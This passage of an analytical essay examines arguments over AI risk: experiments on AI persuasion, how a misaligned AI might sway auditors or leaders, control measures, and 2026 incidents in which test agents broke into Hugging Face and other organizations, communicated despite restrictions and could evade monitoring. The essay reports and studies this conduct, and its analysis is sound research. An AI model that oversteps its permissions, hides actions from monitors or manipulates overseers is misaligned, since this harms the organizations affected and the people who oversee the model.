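The number of claims is probably only part of the explanation. Slowing the AI also gave people more time to think of objections, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The figures for coaching imply that the debaters made only four or five claims per conversation even after coaching, yet they did as well as a slowed-down AI that made 12, so something else must have helped them. The researchers also don't know why claims persuade. Each might add a little, or a long list might be more likely to contain the one argument a particular person cares about. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

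Evidence for this mechanism comes from more than one set of experiments. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, drew on nearly 77,000 participants and 91,000 conversations, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). The technology news site DIGIT reports that models instructed to emphasize facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models instructed simply to persuade. Emphasizing facts also worked better than storytelling or moral appeals. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson adds, in a column published in Bulgarian by Investor.bg as *АІ ботовете са станали плашещо добри в политическата пропаганда*, that a 200-word statement by AI was not especially persuasive, but a ten-minute conversation was.

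An AI's claims do not have to be true to persuade people. Olson writes that when the researchers had one OpenAI model give a lot of information, the accuracy of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. According to DIGIT, the AI Security Institute cautioned that this doesn't mean falsehoods persuade better than truths. A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of reliable ones and start using weaker ones. The 2026 experiments support that reading, since accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. They also suggest that listeners were poor at noticing falsehoods, because the share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

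Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, defines persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them (*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, 2026). The results above make this distinction harder to apply, because a participant who received 37 claims in a quarter of an hour could inspect any of them but would have had to leave the conversation to check more than a handful.

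If AI wins mainly through speed, it may have less room to improve than its large lead suggests. The AI wrote about 1,900 words in a typical conversation, which an average adult needs around eight minutes to read, and it already replied almost instantly. Writing faster would gain it little, because people can only read so fast. Better systems would have to make each claim more persuasive, perhaps by working out which claims matter to the reader. The results for the slowed-down AI show that the models in the second experiment were no better at this than coached debaters, but they don't show how much better an AI could be.

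### From opinions to actions

Participants lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to the first three experiments. The fourth involved money. Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, competed with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a conversation of about ten minutes, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a canvasser by 6.6 pence. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who did gave more.

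This win is impressive because the professionals were raising money for a cause they knew well, but the setting may have put them at a disadvantage. Canvassers presumably work mostly by talking rather than typing. In all four experiments, the researchers also disabled copying and pasting and stopped the human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. A fundraiser who normally works by text message could paste in prepared answers.

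In a separate study, five of the same researchers tested whether AI could get people to act politically. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to 14,779 British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to another website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive messages from the organization behind the petition. The conversations, which lasted seven minutes on average, raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

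The data don't support the idea that people signed because the AI had changed their minds. The first experiment compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, and the second compared eight persuasion strategies. In both, the ones that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlations between the two effects were 0.05 and 0.18, neither distinguishable from zero. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. Getting people to plan how they would act did better, at 21.2, and letting the model mix all the strategies did best, at 23.7.

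The lack of a correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds. With only 15 and eight cases to compare, the analyses could have missed even a moderate correlation. All eight strategies also worked fairly well at getting signatures, which left little variation to explain. A further analysis, which the researchers describe as exploratory, is more informative. It found that the AI mostly changed the opinions of people who did not already support the petition, but gained most of the extra signatures by mobilizing people who did.

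That matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because someone who signs a petition they already agree with is hardly acting against their own interest. It also means the number of claims, which explains changes of opinion fairly well, may not explain why AI beat the canvassers at raising money. The donation experiment used more practical facts, about what each gift would achieve. But participants rated the AI above the canvassers on everything the researchers asked about, including whether it had helped them plan a donation and led them from small commitments to larger ones. These ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced, so nobody yet knows which technique made the AI better at raising money.

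### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recontacted everyone from their four experiments. In the first three, 2,782 people rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. AI was still 1.5 points ahead. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, its participants received another £1 and could again give some of it away. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

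The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, and it includes only people who chose to return, though those who had talked to an AI returned at about the same rate as those who had talked to a person. The follow-up helps with one doubt about the original results, that participants may have reported what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, because people have little reason to keep that up ten months later. The remaining change therefore looks real, but it is only about one-seventh of the original effect.

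How much the fading matters depends on what the persuader wants. A campaign that talks to a voter once in January will have little effect on their vote in November, even if it changed their mind that day. But the effect at the end of the conversation is what matters when the persuader wants someone to transfer money, reveal a password or approve an AI's request for access, because regretting the action a month later doesn't undo it.

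Participants also had only one conversation on an issue in each experiment, whereas many people use chatbots every day. Repeated conversations might sustain or strengthen the effect, or people might tire of the arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions researchers still need to test. Effects on elections and public opinion depend on the effect of repetition and on how many people would have such conversations without being paid.

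### Acting against one's own interest

None of these experiments settles whether Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is right. In the 2026 donation experiment, participants could give up at most £1, which the researchers had just given them, and the money went to a well-known charity. That is an even weaker test of acting against self-interest than giving away £20 on such terms. Nobody asked the participants to hand over savings, break a rule at work or give a machine control of anything. They had agreed to take part, for about £12 an hour, and had no reason to be wary.

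The results do undermine the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor expected trained people to be close to the limit of what anyone can achieve in areas such as forecasting and persuasion. They may be right about forecasting, but in text conversations with little at stake, AI shifted people's views one and a half times as far as elite debaters did, so trained persuaders were not close to the limit. Skeptics can still argue that people resist harder when they have more to lose, and that this resistance limits AI and human persuaders alike. That is plausible, but it is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

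*AI is Not Normal Technology* cites some cases with higher stakes. People have linked several suicides to chatbots, including that of a fourteen-year-old, and a man tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after conversations with an AI companion. These cases cannot show whether the person would have done the same without the AI, or how the AI's influence compares with that of a trained human. They are also very rare among the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots. Still, a few people may be unusually easy to influence, which an average would not reveal, and someone looking for an accomplice needs only one such person. That person would also have to control something worth having, so fewer people would qualify.

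Other persuaders might also do better than the ones in these experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues mention salespeople, negotiators, politicians and anyone the listener already knows and trusts. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), written for the research organization Forethought, argues that AI probably does not yet beat professionals outside the lab. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships, capturing attention and inventing ideologies, and compares the highest human level with Henry Kissinger's diplomacy. By that standard, a 14-minute chat about British policy involves only a small part of the skill. Linch also thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

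A better test of the prediction would use the participants' own money, in amounts they would miss, and reward them for refusing. It would also need to test trained human persuaders on people with the same incentives. Ethics committees would limit such experiments, so laboratory studies may never provide direct evidence about truly harmful requests.

Even a clear result in the skeptics' favor would not fully support the premise, because giving power to an AI may not feel like a sacrifice. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could try to influence its auditors. An auditor has advantages that the participants lacked, including a warning, colleagues and time to check the system's claims. But an auditor who wrongly approves a system gives up nothing at that moment, and may please an employer who is eager to release it. The same is true of a manager who lets an AI agent handle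 the company's payments because it saves two salaries. Neither sees the decision as against their own interest, so self-interest gives them no reason to refuse.

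## Can persuasive AI move a whole society?

An AI that persuades one auditor or manager has changed one decision, but to change an election result or a country's opinion of a law, it would have to persuade a great many people. The experiments in which AI beat expert persuaders leave out most of what makes this difficult, because the researchers paid people to take part and no opponent argued back.

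In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) follow the political scientist John Zaller in dividing political persuasion into two steps. A voter must receive a message before accepting or rejecting it. Most research on AI persuasion measures how far people accept a message they have already received. But campaigns spend heavily on the first step, buying advertisements and knocking on doors to get voters' attention.

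### Exposure and persuasiveness

Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that the number of people who see a message usually matters more than how persuasive it is. This is because the most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times more persuasive than average ones. Tappin also helped design the experiments in which AI beat the debaters, so he is unlikely to doubt that AI can persuade.

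Suppose that 5% of voters each have one conversation with an AI that moves them 12.9 points on a 0 to 100 scale, as in the experiments. The average across all voters then moves by 0.05 × 12.9, or about 0.65 points. Months later, when the shift among that 5% has faded to 1.9 points, the average is only about 0.1 points from where it started. An advertisement a tenth as persuasive would also move the average by about 0.65 points if half of all voters saw it.

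In a country with 40 million voters, reaching even 5% would take two million conversations of about 14 minutes each. Paying people £12 an hour to talk, as the experiments did, would cost about £5.6 million. A national campaign might be able to afford that, but it would reach only people willing to discuss politics with a stranger for £2.80.

A shift in agreement also may not change how someone votes. Someone who moves from 20 to 33 on the scale still opposes the policy, while someone who moves from 45 to 58 now supports it but may vote for the same party as before, out of habit or because they care more about taxes. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments on American campaigns. They concluded that the best estimate of the effect of canvassing and advertising on people's choice of candidate in general elections is zero. Some campaigns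 did shift voters by contacting them long before election day, but the shift faded. The review covers human canvassers and conventional advertising, so it doesn't measure how well AI would do. But if a canvasser's effect is close to zero, an AI twice as effective would still have an effect close to zero.

In Stanford HAI's *The Disinformation Machine*, an article about an early study of AI propaganda, the political scientist Michael Tomz points out that small effects can matter when an election is close. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. A shift of a tenth of a percentage point in the vote could decide an election that close, but so could chance factors such as rain on polling day, so anyone who wants reliable control over who governs needs a much larger effect.

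In experiments with more than 10,000 people, Chen and colleagues found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign advertisements and a video of a human advocate. Including the cost of reaching voters, they estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. They still thought that chatbots probably posed no substantial threat to democracy at the time, because a campaign can buy more advertising much more easily than it can get more people to chat with a bot.

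Their chatbots were weaker than those of late 2026 and wrote fewer than 300 words in a typical conversation, while the AI that beat the debaters wrote about 1,900. A better chatbot would lower the cost per persuaded voter but would not by itself make more people want to talk to it.

Opponents can use AI too. If two parties run equally good AI campaigns and reach the same number of people, their effects roughly cancel, however large each would have been alone. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect most people to keep consuming little political news even when AI is everywhere, and lasting changes in public opinion to remain difficult. Their forecast is based on how people have behaved so far, and it is reasonable for campaigns that have to compete for attention.

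### Warnings and labels

People may also become harder to persuade once they know what an AI is trying to do. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with an AI instructed to change their views. Some participants first read a short warning that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Adding information about which way the AI would argue made no clear difference. The warning did not noticeably reduce participants' trust in AI in general.

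In absolute terms, the reduction was only about two points on the 0 to 100 scale, because the AI had not moved people very far. The percentage is also uncertain. The AI usually argued against the participant's first answer, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, even if nobody argues with them. Some of the change was therefore probably not persuasion, so the warning may have removed more than half of the AI's real persuasive effect.

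Orchinik and Rand measured people's views right after the conversation, and their paper has not yet gone through peer review. A warning may also stop working on someone who has seen it every day for a year. If a warning did cut the 12.9-point effect that AI achieved in the larger experiments by 48%, 6.7 points would remain, which is about what the professional canvassers achieved with people who had received no warning.

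Labels that only say who wrote a message seem to do much less. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favor of a policy that people rarely discuss, such as paying college athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. About 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, but the label made no clear difference to how much they changed their minds. Compared with no label, the estimated difference was 0.1 points, with a margin of error of about 1.8. Older people, however, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

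That experiment, from July 2024, used single messages, but Chen and colleagues found a similar result in conversations. Their chatbot was as persuasive when it introduced itself as an AI as when it claimed to be human, both immediately and five weeks later.

Warnings may work better than labels because they tell people that someone may have selected the facts to win them over, which is a reason to doubt the argument. Knowing only that a machine wrote it gives them little reason to think it is wrong. This explanation is tentative because the results come from separate experiments. If it is right, the labels that the European Union's AI Act requires will tell people where a message came from without making it much less persuasive.

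Campaigns that openly use AI may alienate the people they contact. For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) presented descriptions of campaign outreach to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. The descriptions varied in whether a human or an AI chatbot would conduct the conversation, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade. In both countries, people considered outreach by AI less acceptable than outreach by humans and more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinions. They also thought worse of the organization behind it and were more inclined to avoid the campaign in future. Openly persuasive outreach did worse than informational outreach on the same measures.

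These penalties could make it harder for campaigns to find an audience. But people's willingness to take part in the conversation, the outcome most directly related to exposure, was the only one on which AI did not do consistently worse. The participants were also judging a description. A campaign that hid its use of AI would avoid the penalty unless someone found out.

### The audience that chatbots already have

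A campaign has to find people who will listen, while chatbot companies already have an audience because people come to them with questions. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbot brands had a combined 121 million daily users in March 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues write that hundreds of millions of people now talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and cite studies in which such conversations shifted people's political views.

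Tappin's argument can also support the opposite conclusion. If exposure matters more than persuasiveness, a product that half the voters use could have a large effect even if it were only slightly biased, just like the weak advertisement that half of them see. People who ask a chatbot to explain a tax proposal don't expect a campaign message, so they have less reason to be on guard. The company that supplies the chatbot decides what appears on the screen, and it would be unlikely to warn users if it wanted to influence them.

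Even if every campaign had access to the same AI, suppliers could still favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for and which they will refuse. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power would then go to the suppliers of persuasive AI rather than its users. Suppliers also have a lot of control over whether the AI tells the truth, because listeners in the experiments were poor at noticing false claims.

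A company that tried this could be caught, because anyone can put the same question to several chatbots and publish the answers, and employees can talk to journalists. Its customers could then switch to a competitor. Small biases would be harder to detect, especially if the chatbot only left things out. These checks would also be much weaker in a country where the state controls the AI companies and the press. Nyhan and colleagues doubt that AI will transform politics, but they expect some of its greatest political effects to come from governments that build their preferred narratives into the technology.

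### Repeated conversations

Fading matters much less if people talk to a chatbot often and each conversation reinforces the last. In one of their experiments, Chen and colleagues questioned participants again after five weeks and found that 57% of the chatbot's effect remained. If views faded at a steady rate, people would keep about 89% of any shift from one week to the next. Suppose that someone has one conversation a week and that each adds s points. The total shift would then rise toward

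s / (1 − 0.89)

which is about nine times s. A weekly shift of 1.3 points, a tenth of the effect in the experiments, would level off at about 12 points. If this happened to half of all voters, the average would move by 6 points, compared with 0.65 in the earlier example.

This is only an illustration, and it assumes that the fiftieth conversation persuades as well as the first, which may be far too generous. Within a single conversation, later claims add much less than earlier ones, and someone who has already heard the best arguments for a policy may have little left to learn from the AI. Whether later conversations work as well as the first could change the estimated effect on society about tenfold.

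Research on other media offers some guidance. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) write in *Dynamic Persuasion* that researchers and pundits have generally accepted that the effects of partisan media accumulate with exposure, but treat this as an assumption that needs testing. Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025), in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, report that repeated exposure to similarly biased online content can produce increasingly large shifts in opinions and voting preferences. This supports the idea that effects accumulate, although a few exposures to biased content differ from months of conversation with a chatbot that also helps with everyday tasks.

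Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, might have more influence than ordinary ones. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) cited Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot, and warned that systems with personal connections to their users could make political advertising much more effective. They also thought AI could change opinion quickly because it can talk to millions of people directly, without waiting for them to persuade one another. This was speculation in 2023, and later experiments don't test it because they use single conversations. AI may not beat a persuader whom the listener already knows and trusts, but a chatbot may be that trusted persuader for someone who has confided in it every evening for two years.

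### Who gains from persuasion

Persuasive AI most obviously benefits whoever uses it. Large companies, political parties and governments can afford the best systems and could use them to replace the professional persuaders they now employ. But cheap persuasion could also help a small charity compete with a rich one, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out. Voters might even be better informed if a conversation with a fairly accurate chatbot replaced a misleading advertisement. The effect on society depends on what people would otherwise have read or watched.

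None of this gives the AI itself any power. If a party uses a chatbot to win an election, the party takes office and the chatbot's position doesn't change. A system would benefit from persuasion only if it had aims of its own and persuaded people to support something that served those aims, such as weaker regulation of AI or more data centers. A secret mass campaign would be a risky way to do this, because millions of conversations leave records and some of the people involved would complain or compare their conversations.

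A misaligned AI might do better to persuade a few people with authority than a whole society. In a government or company with a strict hierarchy, anyone who can influence the leader can indirectly influence everyone who takes the leader's orders. In a dictatorship, persuading one person might be enough. A leader who uses AI to summarize reports and draft decisions is already exposed to its influence, and the effect has to last only until the leader signs the decision. The AI could also offer something in return for cooperation, such as a military advantage over a rival state.

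It is hard to say how well this would work, because the experiments used online volunteers, and a minister may be much harder to persuade. Powerful people are used to lobbying, and their advisers and rivals will argue the other side. Many are also difficult to contact, since their offices check who is writing to them. A crude attempt could backfire if the minister reported it and the developer shut the system down.

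An AI that already worked as an adviser could give good advice for months and use the trust it had earned only when two options were nearly equal and one of them suited its own aims. An official who followed that advice would have little reason to suspect anything, because a careful human adviser might have recommended the same option.

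## Can AI act only where people let it?

The third premise of the skeptical argument is that an AI can act only where people let it, and that they can withdraw permission. Much of what a clever or persuasive system might do depends on the access people give it. For example, an AI adviser can wait months for the right moment to mislead an official only if somebody gave it the job and leaves it there.

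The strongest case for this premise is that an AI system depends on people, however intelligent it is. It owns nothing and earns nothing. It runs on computers owned by a company that buys chips and electricity from other companies, and people maintain the equipment. The system can't open a bank account, sign a contract or go to court in its own name. Whoever runs its computers can refuse it a network connection, cancel its passwords or stop the program. A program can't do anything on a computer that someone has switched off, whereas a human fugitive can hide with friends and live on borrowed money.

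Grace calls the access and standing that society grants "affordances", and people may choose to give AI systems very few of them. For example, a system that writes advertisements could do little for itself except add wording that slightly serves its own aims and still satisfies the client.

Grace acknowledges that this could fail if nobody can stop AI systems from talking. They might persuade people to hand them power by claiming to be an oppressed minority that suffers.

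### Ordinary means of control

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor complain that discussions of AI control focus on two extremes. One is to give the AI aims reliable enough that people can leave safety decisions to it. The other is to have a person approve everything it does. They think both have a limited role. Approving every action gives up most of the benefit of automation, so the person ends up approving everything without proper review, or the firm loses business to a less careful competitor.

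Many of the methods they prefer come from computer security and safety engineering. Suppose a company uses an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks rather than only answering questions) to pay its bills. Under the principle of least privilege, the agent gets only the access its job requires, so it can pay suppliers on an approved list but can't add new ones or read personnel files. Monitoring software alerts an employee when a payment looks unusual. A circuit breaker stops all payments if the day's total passes a set limit, and a one-day delay on large payments gives the company time to cancel them. Every few months, auditors compare the payments with the invoices. These measures would limit the damage even if nobody knew whether the agent was badly designed, under the control of a thief or pursuing aims of its own.

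Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI systems to earn access gradually. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible might take the order too literally and ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would then shut it down and redesign it, so it would never reach a job where such literal obedience could cause a catastrophe. A deceptive system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as an important engineering problem that developers can work on by examining a system's internals and using other AI systems to look for deception.

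### The checkpoints argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out a more general version of this idea, which they call the checkpoints argument. It grants, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence is possible and that its aims might conflict with human values. But before it could destroy humanity, people would have to let it through several checkpoints:

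- They would have to build it.
- They would have to give up control of the energy, chips and other resources it needs.
- They would have to automate the economy fully.
- They would have to give it access to weapons of mass destruction or the means of biological warfare.
- They would have to fail to shut it down once it became a threat.

People could prevent the catastrophe by intervening at any of these points. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent and all-powerful computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people much as people depend on plants for oxygen, so it would have reason to preserve humanity until machines ran the whole economy. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice and turn off the computers if an AI tried to wipe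 them out. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk from AI, mainly from people misusing it.

People might not intervene even if they could, and Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that they still could at most of the checkpoints. They argue that a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, impersonate people and exploit unknown flaws in the software of banks and armed forces. Nobody would need to grant it access to weapons if it could break in. It could foresee an attempt to shut it down, store copies of itself in many places and deter people with threats. Power grids and payment systems might also come to depend on it so heavily that switching it off would cause widespread disruption.

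Most of these objections assume a superintelligence, which many skeptics doubt will ever exist. That assumption is fair against Richards and Schmidt, because the checkpoints argument starts by accepting superintelligence. The objections are less convincing to someone who doubts that intelligence brings much power. Swoboda and colleagues infer from a superintelligence's mental abilities that it would probably find ways to get resources without human help, but anyone who accepts premise 1 would dispute that such abilities are enough to get money, computers and weapons.

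Two of the objections apply to systems much less capable than a superintelligence. People can come to depend on a system too much to switch it off even if it isn't intelligent, as banks depend on their computers. And today's AI systems can already break into networks.

The earliest checkpoint is the decision to build the system, and the objection to relying on it doesn't presuppose superintelligence either. To stop there, people would have to recognize that they were about to build something dangerous and cooperate to prevent anyone from building it. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people would do either. New abilities have appeared in AI models without warning, and the tools for examining how a model works can produce plausible but misleading results. Competition also gives companies a reason to play down the risks. When an open letter in 2023 asked AI developers to pause for six months,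 none of the leading companies did. This evidence is about people and companies, so skeptics about superintelligence have as much reason as anyone to take it seriously.

Premise 3 therefore holds only if AI systems stay within their permissions and people keep those permissions narrow. Events in 2026 provided evidence about both conditions.

### Agents that exceeded their permissions

In July 2026, a group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hendrix (2026) reports in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and that OpenAI announced a few days later that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities internally and had made them less likely to refuse such tasks. METR's independent investigation,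 published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

The test required the agents to solve difficult hacking problems, but not to attack a real company. An early account, Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, said the agents attacked Hugging Face because it stored the test's solutions. METR later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. On either account, they were pursuing a high score, which was close to what their developers had asked for, but by means nobody had authorized.

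More cases became public over the following months. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) mentions OpenAI agents that used an old wiki to communicate with one another despite restrictions, and others that attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code. The Geek's *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения* reports that OpenAI's models also gained unintended access to the websites of Australian government agencies during internal training and testing. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized and admitted that the company had handled the matter badly. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

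Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. On July 30, it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. In an incident report on its own cyber testing, the UK government's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

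The institute's result can look reassuring or worrying. About 92% of the runs contained no unsanctioned action, but someone who ran such a test 1,000 times could expect about 80 runs with at least one. The rate comes from cyber tests, so it is weak evidence of how often an agent would overstep while booking flights or sorting invoices.

### Whose failure was it?

Mistakes by people contributed to several of these incidents. Anthropic had misconfigured its evaluations, and a flaw in OpenAI's test environment let the agents in the July attack reach the internet. Many cybersecurity specialists therefore blame ordinary negligence, and some critics think talk of rogue AI benefits the companies. In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, argues that OpenAI stresses how dangerous its technology is to suggest that it is powerful and worth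 investing in. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators who focus on the models' behavior rather than management's decisions risk helping the company defend itself.

In *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) objects to a widely read description of the agents as a series of "secret AI civilizations". He quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who also finds such language misleading but accepts that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things".

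These critics are probably right about who should answer for the damage, but their explanation does not support the premise that AI acts only where people let it. OpenAI did not decide to let its agents into Hugging Face, and it would have stopped them if it had known. A skeptic could reply that leaving a gap in a barrier counts as letting the agents through. That makes the premise always true but no longer reassuring, because people can then "let" an AI do something without knowing about it or wanting it. Swoboda and colleagues make a similar point about the claim that every AI risk comes down to human frailty, which becomes trivial if its defenders count every possible accident as frailty.

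It is harder to judge how far the incidents generalize. OpenAI had told its models to act like hackers and had weakened their refusals, so the July attack is poor evidence of how an email assistant would behave. Still, companies have to run such tests if they want to know what their models can do. If a system exceeds its limits when given a difficult hacking task, it needs reliable barriers around it.

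### How Kapoor and Narayanan changed their view

Kapoor and Narayanan responded to the incidents in September in an essay. They agree with the security specialists that OpenAI took inadequate precautions, and they think known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they think these methods may stop working as agents become more capable. They want more research on control, better tools and changes in how companies are run, and they think the companies should be liable for what their agents do.

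They also admit that in their original essay they were "too confident" that companies would take basic precautions, underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity, and paid too little attention to risks that arise before a model's release. This last admission weakens their argument that systems earn access by behaving well in less important jobs. The July failure happened during testing, before the agents had earned any access. To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, developers have to give it dangerous tasks before they know how it will behave.

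Kapoor and Narayanan think the incidents support another part of their view, that dangerous behavior will show up while it is still fairly harmless. The agents were bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reacted fiercely even though the damage was small. Kapoor and Narayanan expect early failures like these to give people time to respond. The record so far fits this view, but it includes only incidents that someone noticed, so it would leave out any agents that hid their actions well.

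On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, The Straits Times reports. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

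### Noticing in time

Being able to switch an AI off helps only if someone knows they need to. In the known cases, developers regained control of their systems, which supports the premise. Schmidt was less accurate in saying that people would notice. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August, dates the attack to July 11 to 13. OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. By then Hugging Face had noticed and announced the intrusion, but it could not tell whose agents were responsible or switch them off.

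A week's delay did little harm in this case. The agents had spent their effort on a test score, and they were running on OpenAI's computers, so the company could stop them once it realized what had happened. Stopping them would have been much harder if they had copied themselves to machines elsewhere.

Some legislators doubt that companies will always be able to stop their own systems. A bill introduced in Congress in July would require developers of the most powerful AI to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut it down, though someone would still have to decide when to use that ability.

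Restricting what AI may do can also hinder people trying to stop an attack. According to Straight Arrow, Hugging Face used a Chinese model to defend itself because safeguards prevented OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial models from analyzing the intrusion. A defender studying malicious code may need much the same help as an attacker. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a model often can't determine from a request whether it is helping someone do harm. Defenders' need for such help also gives companies a respectable reason to relax their safeguards.

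### The pressure to grant access

An agent that drafts replies to customers saves a company some work. It saves more if it can also send them, and still more if it can issue refunds without approval. Narayanan and Kapoor call letting AI carry out larger tasks from end to end an "ever-present temptation". They expect the risks to act as a natural check, because people find it harder to follow and correct what such a system does. They think poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business, though regulation should strengthen the incentive to keep people in control.

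Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is the self-driving car. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the industry in safety and has done well commercially. Its rival Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse safety results and lost its license. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was known for being lax about safety. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the market did not discipline social media companies in the same way, because it is much harder to show that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm than that a car caused a crash.

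AI agents could resemble either. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, the company can trace the mistake and will want to prevent another. If hundreds of decisions gradually drift from what managers would have chosen, the managers may never be able to identify a specific failure. Companies also have little financial reason to prevent harm to outsiders. Suppose wider access for an agent would save a company $100,000 a year but carry a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing $20 million in damage. The expected damage is $200,000 a year, so a company that had to pay for all of it would refuse. If three-quarters of the damage fell on others, the company's own expected loss would be only $50,000 a year, and granting access would look profitable.

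Hugging Face was one of those outsiders when OpenAI's agents broke into it. Kapoor and Narayanan propose making AI companies liable, which would shift more of the cost onto the company that grants the access. By November, according to Nguyen and colleagues, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were investigating the incident. Those investigations could have a similar effect.

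Competition between countries may be harder to manage. Narayanan and Kapoor saw little reason for countries to race toward careless use of AI, because accidents mostly hurt the country where they happen. They compared AI with nuclear power, where local fears of accidents led to caution. But they excluded cyberattacks from that comparison and military AI from their whole analysis. An agent on the internet can easily do damage abroad, as the Australian government found. A general who fears that the enemy's weapons will react faster has a strong reason to take people out of the decision, whatever the commercial incentives.

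### When developers held back

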